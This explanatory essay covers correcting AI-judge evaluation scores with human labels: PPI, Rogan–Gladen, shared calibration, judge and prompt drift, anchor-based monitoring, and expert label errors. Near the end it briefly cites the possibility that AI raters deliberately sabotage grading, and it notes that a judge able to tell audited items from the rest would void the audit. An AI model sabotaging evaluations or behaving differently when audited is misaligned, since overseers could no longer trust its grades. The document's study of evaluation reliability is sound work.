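| PPI | Average gap between label and verdict | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 | 0.67 |

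None of the estimates in the last column is close to the truth, but fresh labels correct this. If the expert grades 200 random answers from the new model, about 100 will be correct and the judge will have passed about 140. The average gap (expert minus judge) is −0.20, so PPI gives 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Rogan–Gladen with freshly measured error rates also centres on 0.50, but its standard error is 0.073, compared with 0.036 for PPI and 0.032 for PPI++.

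A judge's specificity can fall even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose it catches 80% of short incorrect answers but only 50% of long ones. If two thirds of the old model's incorrect answers were short, the judge's specificity on that model was 0.7. It would be 0.5 on a new model that writes only long answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt can break their assumption in this way, and suggest measuring the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers. That works here, but the specificity for long answers would be estimated from only about 27 of the 80 incorrect answers in a calibration set like the running example's.

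Some changes alter the judge's error rates but not the chance that an answer with a given verdict is good. If the developer in the running example discards half of the answers that the judge rejected, 6,600 passed answers and 1,700 rejected ones remain. A passed answer still has an 82% chance of being good and a rejected one an 18% chance, so the mapping gives the right accuracy for the remaining set, 0.69. But the judge now appears to have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.54, and Rogan–Gladen with the old rates overestimates the accuracy at 0.83. Neither assumption is safer in general. Rogan–Gladen suits a change in the share of answers that are good, while a mapping suits a change in how the developer selects answers by their scores.

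### Old labels or fresh ones

Lee and colleagues differ from people who prefer PPI mainly on this point. They argue that developers collect expensive labels in advance and don't update them, while the data to be scored arrive in batches of varying quality. The share of good answers will therefore differ between the two sets, but the judge's error rates should stay the same because the same judge grades both with the same prompt. In their simulation, the accuracy on the new data was 0.5 and the accuracy in the calibration set ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while the alternatives were biased whenever the two accuracies differed. Over that range, PPI's error for the running example's judge would run from −10 to +10 points.

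The simulation held the judge's error rates fixed, so it does not show whether real judges' error rates stay fixed. The proof by Chen and colleagues that PPI is more precise also rests on an assumption, that the sample is drawn at random from the items being scored. They leave distribution shift to future work.

Their data do include some limited evidence about real judges. On Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 with Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from only about 20 to 30 votes, so the gap between the highest and lowest is a little over two standard errors. This suggests a real difference, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because this is the most extreme of several possible comparisons.

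Reusing old labels is especially attractive when a developer has many models to score. Suppose there are ten models, with 10,000 verdicts on each, and a total budget of 200 labels. With 20 labels per model, PPI++ has a standard error of about 0.12 for the difference between two models with accuracies of 0.60 and 0.70, which is too large to distinguish them. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the developer can use all 200 labels to measure those rates once, and Rogan–Gladen then estimates the difference with a standard error of about 0.015. But if specificity is 0.2 lower on one model, as in the example above, the estimate for that model is off by more than ten points, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Lee and colleagues are right that reuse saves a great deal of labelling, but the developer needs some evidence that the error rates are stable.

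*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) treats it as fundamental that a score mapping learned on one version of a system has no average error on the next, and it lets the developer check this with a small labelled audit instead of assuming it. The audit computes PPI's average gap, with the mapped scores in place of the verdicts. In the first case in the table, where the mapping is 16 points too high, about 50 labels would reveal the error four times in five. Detecting a five-point error with the same reliability would take about 500, so a small audit that finds nothing rules out only large errors.

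### Sharing calibration between compared models

The budget example above uses *shared calibration*, in which one calibration set corrects the scores of several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the judge treats the models differently.

If a developer applies Rogan–Gladen to models A and B with the same error rates, the specificity cancels out of the difference:

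estimated difference = (raw score of B − raw score of A) / J.

Shared calibration therefore only enlarges the raw difference between two models. It can't reverse their order, so it doesn't help a developer who suspects that the raw scores rank them wrongly.

Fiedler also derives the bias in one model's score when the error rates come from another model. If A is the true accuracy of the model being scored, and the changes are its own rates minus the borrowed ones, the bias is

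[A × change in sensitivity − (1 − A) × change in specificity] / J,

where J is the borrowed value. In the earlier example this is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.17, which is the difference between 0.67 and 0.50. If J were 0.2, the same change in specificity would produce a bias of 0.50. This 1/J amplification isn't peculiar to Rogan–Gladen. A judge shrinks true differences between models by a factor of J, so any method that recovers them from the verdicts with shared error rates has to divide by J, and it divides the mismatch as well. Fiedler shows that PPI++, if it has to be unbiased with another model's calibration set, needs a weight of exactly 1/J and becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

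In simulations, Fiedler compared two models with a true difference of five points and set the judge's sensitivity equal to its specificity on each model. One set varied the judge's quality and kept J 0.05 higher on the second model. Even this small mismatch made the intervals from shared Rogan–Gladen miss the true difference too often at moderate values of J, and they missed it more often as J fell. The other set fixed J at 0.3 on the first model and raised it on the second. When the gap in J reached 0.3, shared Rogan–Gladen was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals covered the true difference less often. Giving each model its own labels removed much of the bias but left wide intervals. PPI++, which also used labels from each model, kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

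### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key supplied the trusted labels. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

A random third of the questions in each subject formed the calibration set, and the rest were for testing. Shared Rogan–Gladen used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one with no labelling budget. PPI++ used the same number of labels, split between both models on half of the calibration questions. Versions with twice as many labels covered both models on every calibration question. Fiedler computed the intervals by resampling the calibration and test questions 10,000 times.

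Biology had 717 questions. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 | |
| Raw score | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, own labels (double budget) | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
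| PPI++ | 0.807 | 0.658 | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |
| PPI++ (double budget) | 0.806 | 0.665 | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

Gemma was about five points better than Qwen, but the shared Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's, which gave the raw difference the wrong sign. The shared correction then enlarged the error by dividing that difference by Qwen's J of 0.38. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimate was −0.218, and its interval also excluded zero.

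#### Why PPI++ missed as well

PPI++ gave the correct sign, but its estimates were about ten points too high, and three of the four intervals across the two judges excluded the true difference. Fiedler links these errors to the judges' poor quality, which only partly explains them.

When J is close to zero, the best weight on the judge is also close to zero, and PPI++ falls back on the average of the labels. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Its J was only 0.09, which implies a weight of about 0.08. The PPI++ estimate for Gemma, 0.806, was therefore almost exactly Gemma's accuracy on the 239 calibration questions, while its accuracy on the test questions was 0.766. A good judge would have passed a larger share of Gemma's answers in the calibration set than in the test set, and PPI++ would have lowered the estimate accordingly.

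The judge couldn't repair the estimate because its J was low, but the labels were misleading because of the split. Fiedler divided the questions once, and the calibration questions happened to favour Gemma and disadvantage Qwen. Both judges and both budgets used this split, so the three misses are closer to one unlucky draw than to three separate failures. Qwen's Rogan–Gladen score also suggests an unlucky split, since its interval ended at 0.700, below the true 0.718, even though it used Qwen's own labels. Judging by the width of the intervals, fewer than one random split in a hundred would be this misleading, but Fiedler analysed four subjects and chose biology as the example of failure.

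In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, with a true difference of +0.003. Shared Rogan–Gladen estimated the difference as −0.089 with Mistral Large as the judge and −0.057 with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals excluded zero. The PPI++ estimates were within about a percentage point of the true difference, and their intervals contained it. In law, Mistral Large scored the models at 0.72 and 0.70 when their true accuracies were 0.33 and 0.31. The difference between the raw scores was still almost exactly right, because both scores were about 39 points too high and the errors cancelled out.

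### What J and its change can reveal

Fiedler recommends that anyone who reports corrected scores also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and say whether the models shared a calibration set. Reports that compare models should also include the difference in J between them. Corrected scores are unstable when J is low, and shared calibration is indefensible when the difference in J is clearly not zero. In biology, J was low and clearly differed between the models. It was 0.29 lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's with Mistral Large as the judge, and 0.35 lower with Gemma 4 31B as the judge.

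Fiedler calls these figures warning signals rather than acceptance criteria, and the mathematics results show why. The interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges, but the shared estimates were still wrong.

The difference in J can also miss a bias, however many labels there are, because changes in sensitivity and specificity can offset each other. If sensitivity rises by 0.1 and specificity falls by 0.1, J doesn't change, but by the bias formula a judge with a J of 0.6 overrates the model by 17 points. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.16 lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, partly offset by a sensitivity about 0.06 higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but shared Rogan–Gladen estimated Gemma's lead at 0.208 when the truth was 0.012. The interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero, so a developer who compared sensitivity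 and specificity separately would have had a warning.

These checks also require labels for every model, so shared calibration saves much less labelling. In the running example, detecting a fall in specificity from 0.7 to 0.5 80% of the time would take about 200 labelled outputs from the new model, and the developer could use those labels for PPI++ instead. Fiedler argues that the checks can still be worthwhile, because once a developer has established that a judge is stable across a set of models, later evaluations of those models can share a calibration set.

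### When the judge or its prompt changes

An AI judge can change when its provider updates the model without notice, or when a developer edits its instructions without thinking of the result as a new judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effects of both kinds of change on about 1,500 chatbot answers and 1,500 summaries. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average score on eight of nine criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the same model but giving it stricter instructions, such as choosing the lower mark when torn, lowered the average on eight of the nine, by 0.04 to 0.23. With an old correction, these shifts would look like changes in the quality of the answers.

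The examples in a judge's prompt matter too. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. Its prompt contained four worked examples with verdicts. They varied how many of the four were acceptances and held the 200 answers from each of two datasets fixed, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the prompt. Two people graded the same answers, and another AI model settled their disagreements. On the first dataset, these trusted labels accepted 56.5% of answers. Their error counts imply these rates for the judge:

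| Acceptances among the four examples | Judge accepts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Three | 86.0% | 0.94 | 0.24 |

With three accepting examples, the judge accepted 29.5 points more answers than people did, and 19.5 points more on the second dataset. Three rejecting examples caused no comparable shift towards rejection. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so accepting examples strengthen that tendency while rejecting examples first have to overcome it, though they did not measure this directly.

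The evidence is limited because only one set of examples per dataset had three acceptances, and that set also had a different mix of question types. In a separate test with a single example in the prompt, acceptance rates were 5 to 7 points higher when the example was an acceptance. This supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging results over at least four different sets.

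Their figures also show how badly a reused correction can fail. J is 0.17 with the first balanced set and 0.18 with three acceptances, so checking J alone would reveal almost no change. But if a developer measured the error rates with the first prompt and applied them to verdicts from the three-acceptance prompt, Rogan–Gladen would give an accuracy of (0.86 + 0.54 − 1) / 0.17, or about 240%.

Changes to the judge are the easiest to correct for, because the old labels remain valid. Fiedler points out that the developer only has to run the new judge on the items that already have labels and measure its errors again. This requires keeping the text of those items and recording exactly which model, instructions and examples produced each set of verdicts.

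### When the models under test improve

Rerunning the judge doesn't help when the answers change, because the existing labels apply only to the old answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to judges trained on older, weaker models' answers when stronger models arrive. On a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the stronger models 42% to 50%. The judge saw one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model and had to pick the correct one.

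Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges on weaker models' solutions, using three methods for each. All nine judges were less accurate on stronger models' solutions than on the weaker models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, but the age of the training data also seems to matter, because eight of the nine judges did better on the stronger models' solutions than on the weaker models' when trained on the stronger models' solutions instead. Retraining raised accuracy on the stronger models' solutions in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

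A drop of a few points in a judge's accuracy can bias a corrected score. Suppose a pass/fail judge's sensitivity and specificity both fall from 0.85 to 0.80 when a new model arrives. If that model's true accuracy is 0.90, its raw score is 0.74, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old rates gives 0.84. At a true accuracy of 0.50, the errors from the two outdated rates would cancel. Outdated rates therefore underestimate strong models the most, and strong models are also the ones likely to make the judge less accurate.

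Retrained judges still graded the older models fairly well. Their accuracy on the weaker models' solutions was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on those solutions. A developer can therefore usually replace the old judge outright, provided that they measure the new judge's errors. For one training method, Singh and colleagues also trained the old judges further on newer solutions, which reduced the drop from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

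The judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they were less accurate, by up to 10.2 points, on questions absent from their training than on new solutions to familiar questions. If the calibration set contains questions from the judge's training data, the measured error rates will understate its errors on new questions.

The study covers judges with specialised training, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025. It doesn't show how quickly a general model with a grading prompt would become outdated. *PromptOps* (2026) emphasises that such a judge can also lose agreement with people when the work it grades changes, even if the judge stays the same. Users may start asking about different things, or the company may change its policies.

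### Detecting drift with fresh labels

The most direct check is to keep labelling a small random sample of new items. Suppose the developer's first 200 labels gave an average gap of −0.06, and the developer then replaces the model with the one on which specificity is 0.5. A new random sample of 200 has an expected gap of −0.20. The difference of 0.14 is about three standard errors, so a standard test would detect it about 85% of the time. The developer can also use the new labels to calculate the new correction.

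The gap can change even when the judge's error rates don't. In the running example, it moves from −0.06 to zero if the share of good answers rises from 60% to 75%. This matters only to a developer who uses PPI; one who uses Rogan–Gladen should track sensitivity and specificity separately. The labelled sample has to be random within known groups, and the judge must grade it the same way as everything else. If the judge can tell which items are audited, no guarantee holds, because its errors on those items no longer show how it grades the others.

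*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes this practice in a working system. Each week, people label about 300 explanations, with extra weight on new catalogue items, where drift is most likely. The team compares the judge with a range based on how much the human raters disagree. During a large live test, the judge stayed within the range every week, so the team never had to retune it. The range widens when people disagree more, which avoids penalising the judge for hard cases but makes drift harder to detect when the work becomes more ambiguous. The team also found recurring faults by reading the samples, including gaps in the grading criteria, that the agreement scores had missed.

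For the running example's judge, 300 labels a week would give the gap a standard error of about 0.024. A change of ten points from one week to the next would usually be visible, but a change of three points would take months of pooled samples to confirm. Repeated testing also causes false alarms. A developer who runs a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In a more extreme simulation, Li ran a common test on a moving window of data after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

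Li replaces this with a test that works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and each observation is a bet that the judge's average gap from the human labels has changed from its original value. The stake tends to grow if the gap has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks.

Li applies the bets to *anchors*, a fixed set of old items with human labels that the current judge regrades at regular intervals. Because the items stay the same, a change in their scores must come from the judge. If the scores of new items fall while the anchors' scores stay steady, the product has probably become worse. In simulated streams with 200 anchors, one of which was regraded after every five new items, the test detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60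 on summaries, typically after about 500 new items. With 50 anchors, regraded a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

Anchors can't replace fresh labels, because they don't show how the judge handles new kinds of answer. A judge that favours long answers will grade a set of short anchors the same way every month, even after a new model starts writing long answers. Anchors also lose their value if people's standards change, because the gap between the judge's grades and the old labels no longer shows how far the judge is from what people want now. Li recommends refreshing the set periodically.

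## Errors in the trusted labels themselves

The corrections described so far assume that the expert's labels are correct, as does Chen and colleagues' proof that PPI is unbiased. On average, the judge's pass rate cancels out of PPI's sum, leaving the expert's acceptance rate. If that rate is wrong, the corrected score is wrong by the same amount, and the margin of error doesn't include this error.

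### Random errors

Suppose the expert in the running example gets a random 10% of labels wrong, on good and bad answers alike. The expert accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones, so the average label is

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58,

and the developer reports 0.58 instead of 0.60. PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen give the same result if they use these labels. The general formula, which Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive, is the misclassification equation with the expert in place of the judge. The error therefore depends on the model under test. It disappears at a true accuracy of 0.50, but a model with an accuracy of 0.90 gets 0.82, and the gap between any two models shrinks by a fifth.

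The same labels make the judge look worse than it is:

| | True value | Measured against the expert's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Agreement | 82% | 76% |
| Ceiling on the sample efficiency factor | 1.63 | 1.32 |

If the expert who supplies the trusted labels is right on 90% of both good and bad answers, even a perfect judge would agree with the expert only 90% of the time. When the true score is 0.60, a judge that is right on 95% of both good and bad answers would give a raw score of 0.59. Correcting that score against the expert's labels would lower it to 0.58, doubling the error. Correction can therefore make a score less accurate once the judge is more accurate than the expert.

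If the developer knows the expert's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct the estimate: (0.58 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.60. The standard error grows by a quarter, because the formula divides by the expert's own J of 0.8. Estimating the error rates requires a further set of items with adjudicated labels, and adding more ordinary expert labels doesn't remove the uncertainty about them. Choi and colleagues note that without such a set, one fallible label per answer generally can't determine the true accuracy. Recovering the judge's true sensitivity and specificity also requires assuming that the expert and the judge make mistakes independently.

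Some label errors come from software and all err in the same direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system in which a program turned human reviewers' comments into labels. When a certain piece of text was missing from a record, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer had written that it wasn't. An AI reviewer was therefore marked wrong for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, and an automatic optimiser then deleted the tax rules from its instructions.

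### Mistakes that the expert and the judge share

Independent errors at least lower the measured agreement, which gives the developer some warning. Shared mistakes raise it. Suppose the expert is right about everything except some of the 1,200 incorrect answers that the judge passes, perhaps because they are fluent and confident:

| Wrong passes that also fool the expert | Corrected score | Measured agreement |
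|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 82% |
| 600 | 0.66 | 88% |
| 800 | 0.68 | 90% |
| All 1,200 | 0.72 | 94% |

With 600 shared mistakes, the average gap between the judge and the expert is zero, so the calibration set shows no bias even though the raw score is six points too high. With more than 600, the correction moves the score further from the truth while the judge appears to be getting better. More labels from the same expert would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Finding the problem requires a source that makes different errors, such as a test run of the code, a measurement, or a second expert with much more time.

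Experts can also repeat the judge's mistakes if they see its output. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), one expert rated 180 outputs on forms that already showed the judge's scores. The expert's and judge's scores had a correlation of 0.71, which the paper warns was probably inflated by anchoring. The expert's overall ratings were on average 0.79 points higher than the judge's. If seeing the scores moved the expert's ratings closer to the judge's, the real difference is larger, and a correction based on these ratings would be too small.

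Paying for accuracy may not prevent this. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse whenever the AI was wrong, even though Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for 80% accuracy. It is safer to hide the judge's output until the expert has finished.

### How far experts agree

Comparing experts' labels reveals the mistakes they don't share. If two experts each make independent errors on 10% of items, they disagree on 18% of all items (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

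Physicians grading AI health advice disagree somewhat more often than that. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, includes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a reply meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two graders. If the errors were random and independent, each physician would be wrong about 13% of the time. Two physicians who gave verdicts at random, but marked 77% of criteria as met as the real physicians did, would disagree on 35% of cases. The actual disagreement rate was only a little over a third lower than that.

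An AI grader's score on this benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing how well physicians agree with each other. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, where 1 is a perfect score, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reproduced the result, with a score of 0.707 on 3,000 replies. But physicians agree with each other about as well as the grader agrees with them.

How well experts agree depends heavily on what they have to decide. The professional tasks in *MKA* have explicit pass/fail criteria, while Patwardhan and colleagues asked which of two pieces of work was better. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared marks for analyses of business cases. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had two experts grade each of six models' answers to 413 management problems, which took more than 4,000 hours. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*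 (2026) had experts choose one of four labels for what a model did with its claim after a user disagreed.

| Source | Measure | Between people | Between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Same verdict | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Same preference | 71% | 66% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Marks within 10 percentage points | 46.7% | 40% |
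| Arnal and colleagues | Kendall's τ | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | Cohen's κ | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. A value of 0.34 means two experts order about 67% of pairs the same way. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement.

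A judge that reaches figures like these may still be worse than an expert, although people often treat them as a ceiling. The last row of the table shows why. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* suggests that the low agreement comes largely from the difficulty of the four-way distinction. But on the items where both experts chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. When the four labels were merged into two, based on whether the model kept or dropped its claim, it matched them 85.2% of the time. The judge was therefore missing distinctions that both experts had drawn independently and in the same way.

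In *EuroExec* the judge agreed with individual experts better than the experts agreed with each other. One explanation is that a single expert's ranking contains more random noise than the judge's. This is likelier than Arnal and colleagues' explanation, that the result is an artefact of the judge's more extreme scores, because τ depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching them doesn't change. Arnal and colleagues are on firmer ground in complaining that the judge exaggerated the differences between the six models. The experts' average ratings ran from 3.04 to 4.14 out of 5, while the judge's ran from 2.72 to 4.54. Calibration can reduce this systematic error of scale.

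#### Where the disagreement comes from

Differences in how severely physicians grade explain very little of their disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to which physician was grading, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to the particular case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Adjusting for each rater's severity, as exam boards do, would therefore barely reduce the disagreement.

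Separate panels of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out relevant facts or phrased something ambiguously, but on only 13.4% where the medical question itself had no settled answer. The rate for conversations with no uncertainty was 13.2%. Writing fuller test questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but only modestly, since these tags account for about 3% of its variation.

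### Several labels for each item

If three experts each make independent errors on 10% of answers, their majority verdict is wrong on 2.8%. The developer can get the same result with an average of 2.18 judgements per answer, instead of three, by asking two experts and calling in a third only when they disagree.

Whether adjudication is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. With 200 judgements, raters can label 200 answers once each or produce adjudicated labels for about 92. For a model with a true accuracy of 0.60, the typical error of the average label is 4.0 points with single labels and 5.2 with adjudicated ones, because the smaller sample adds more error than the better labels remove. At an accuracy of 0.90, a 10% error rate in single labels distorts the average far more, and the typical errors are 8.5 points with single labels and 4.1 with adjudicated ones.

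Developers who recheck only the labels that conflict with the judge's verdict will miss any label on which the expert and the judge are both wrong. In the example with 600 shared mistakes, the score would stay at 0.66. This method works well when the expert's mistakes are random. Developers would then reopen about 24% of the labels, and if the recheck is always right, the average label would rise from 0.58 to 0.606.

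Adjudication also has to be independent to remove errors. Three physicians trained on the same outdated guideline will outvote nobody.

### One correct label or a distribution of opinions

The analysis so far treats disagreement as error around a single correct label. For some questions, the developer may instead want to know what share of experts would accept an answer. Suppose 60% of physicians would accept each of a model's answers. A large panel deciding by majority vote would accept every answer and give the model a score of 1.00, whereas scoring each answer by the share of physicians who accept it would give an average of 0.60.

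Whether single labels are biased depends on whether the target is the share of experts who would accept an answer or the majority verdict. If a randomly chosen physician grades each answer, the average label is an unbiased estimate of the share who would accept, and PPI works unchanged. The same labels are far off as estimates of the majority verdict. The share suits questions of taste, priorities or professional judgement, if the experts are a fair sample of the people whose opinion matters. It doesn't suit a factual question, such as whether a stated dose is lethal, because physicians who disagree with the facts are wrong.

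Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping all the labels, so that readers of a benchmark can distinguish a model that was wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians. But with two graders per case, a split verdict could come from an evenly divided profession or from one with a few dissenters. Two labels per case are enough to estimate the average level of disagreement, but not how opinion is distributed on a particular answer.

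Separating contested items from agreed ones also helps interpret a judge's results. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. A judge giving binary verdicts had an agreement of 0.93 with the human label on those replies, 0.80 where three or four people agreed, and 0.755 where only two did. A developer who kept only the unanimous items because their labels are the most reliable would overestimate the judge's overall agreement with the human labels.

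### Standards that change during grading

Experts also change their minds about what they are looking for. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading.

Drift in an expert's standard can give two equally good models different scores. Suppose the expert grows stricter, accepting 65% of the first half of a batch and 55% of the second. If the expert grades all of one model's answers and then all of the other's, the first model leads by ten percentage points. Shuffling the answers removes this advantage. The developer can check for drift by putting some early answers back into the queue near the end. If the standard has changed, the expert needs to regrade the early answers under the final standard.

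*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) measured drift over a longer period by asking experts to rescore business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. All three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. Better evidence comes from a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

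Lin and colleagues found that written criteria captured the experts' judgement poorly, so writing the criteria down and holding experts to them may not solve the problem. They adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each of nine experts, first using only the expert's professional background and then adding the expert's stated criteria. With the criteria, the model reproduced the scores less well for seven experts and better for one. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may have been rationalisations, and a stronger model might have made better use of them. Lin and colleagues conclude that systems should represent a range of expert views instead of a fixed standard. A developer who still needs a single standard will have to renew the trusted labels from time to time, as Li recommends for anchors.

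### Labels from a model calibrated on fifteen human ones

When experts are too expensive, a developer may use one calibrated judge to produce the labels for calibrating another. Wahi reports doing this for a code-quality benchmark of 54 software directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them on a five-point scale and settled disagreements by consensus. The team then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39, nearly three quarters of the total. Wahi acknowledges that the rest of the paper argues against this arrangement, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

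The figure of 0.3 points doesn't measure how accurate the 39 labels are, because the team tuned the labelling model on the same 15 directories it used to measure the error. Any mistakes left in the labels become part of the standard, so a new judge will score higher by repeating them than by correcting them. Wahi's judges all came from one family of models, and they probably share mistakes with the labelling model if it came from that family too.

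In the paper, a judge tuned on a subset of 15 directories matched 80% of the human labels there, but only 51.9% of the labels across all 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. If those 15 are the ones that the engineers scored, the judge matched about 41% of the model's labels. Either overfitting or errors in the model's labels could explain the drop, and the benchmark can't distinguish between them.

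The 39 labels would still be useful as untrusted judgements. If the engineers scored a random sample of those directories without seeing the tuned model's scores, the team could measure the model's errors and correct for them. Until then, only 15 of the benchmark's 54 labels count as trusted.

### Tasks that people cannot judge well

Experts can settle some questions quickly, others with great effort and some not at all, so trusted labels tend to come from the easier items. Suppose the expert in the running example can reliably check 7,000 of the 10,000 answers. The other 3,000, perhaps long proofs or plans with distant consequences, are beyond what the expert can assess:

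| | Checkable (7,000) | Too hard to check (3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,900 | 1,100 |
| Wrongly passed by the judge | 300 | 900 |
| Wrongly rejected by the judge | 400 | 200 |

On the checkable answers, the judge is slightly too strict. PPI therefore raises the overall score from 0.66 to 0.67, and so does Rogan–Gladen, although the true accuracy is 0.60. Both assume that the judge's errors on the checkable answers carry over to the others, and no label in the calibration set can test that. (Researchers who train models on easy problems in the hope that they will handle hard ones rely on a similar assumption.)

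Choi and colleagues show how to calculate the range of accuracies consistent with the labels without any such assumption. The model's accuracy on the checkable answers is 0.70. If all the other answers are wrong, its overall accuracy is 0.49, and if they are all right, it is 0.79. A range that wide is of little use for comparing models, but it reflects the uncertainty about the hard answers. The developer could also report 0.70 and state that it covers only the answers people can check.

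People can check more of the work when it is broken into smaller pieces. Jain and colleagues had people verify single sentences instead of whole responses because good labels were easier to collect that way. Three trained raters labelled each sentence, and the majority vote determined its label. This suits factual claims, but a response can mislead by omission even if every sentence is accurate.

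#### The case for combining people and AI

Jain and colleagues argue that people will still be needed as AI raters improve, for three reasons. People may keep some skills that AI lacks, and a system that exploits the weaknesses of one kind of rater may fail against a mixture of both. AI raters might also deliberately sabotage the grading, whereas societies have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. Finally, human values change, so AI systems will have to keep consulting people, who are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human preference.

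Their experiment, in which people and AI together rated more accurately than either alone, supports only part of this case. They needed trusted labels to show that the combination was better, so they could only test a task that had good labels. They expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and they suspect that for some subjects, such as moral reasoning, there is already no good way to get them. They also cite a review which found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two working alone.

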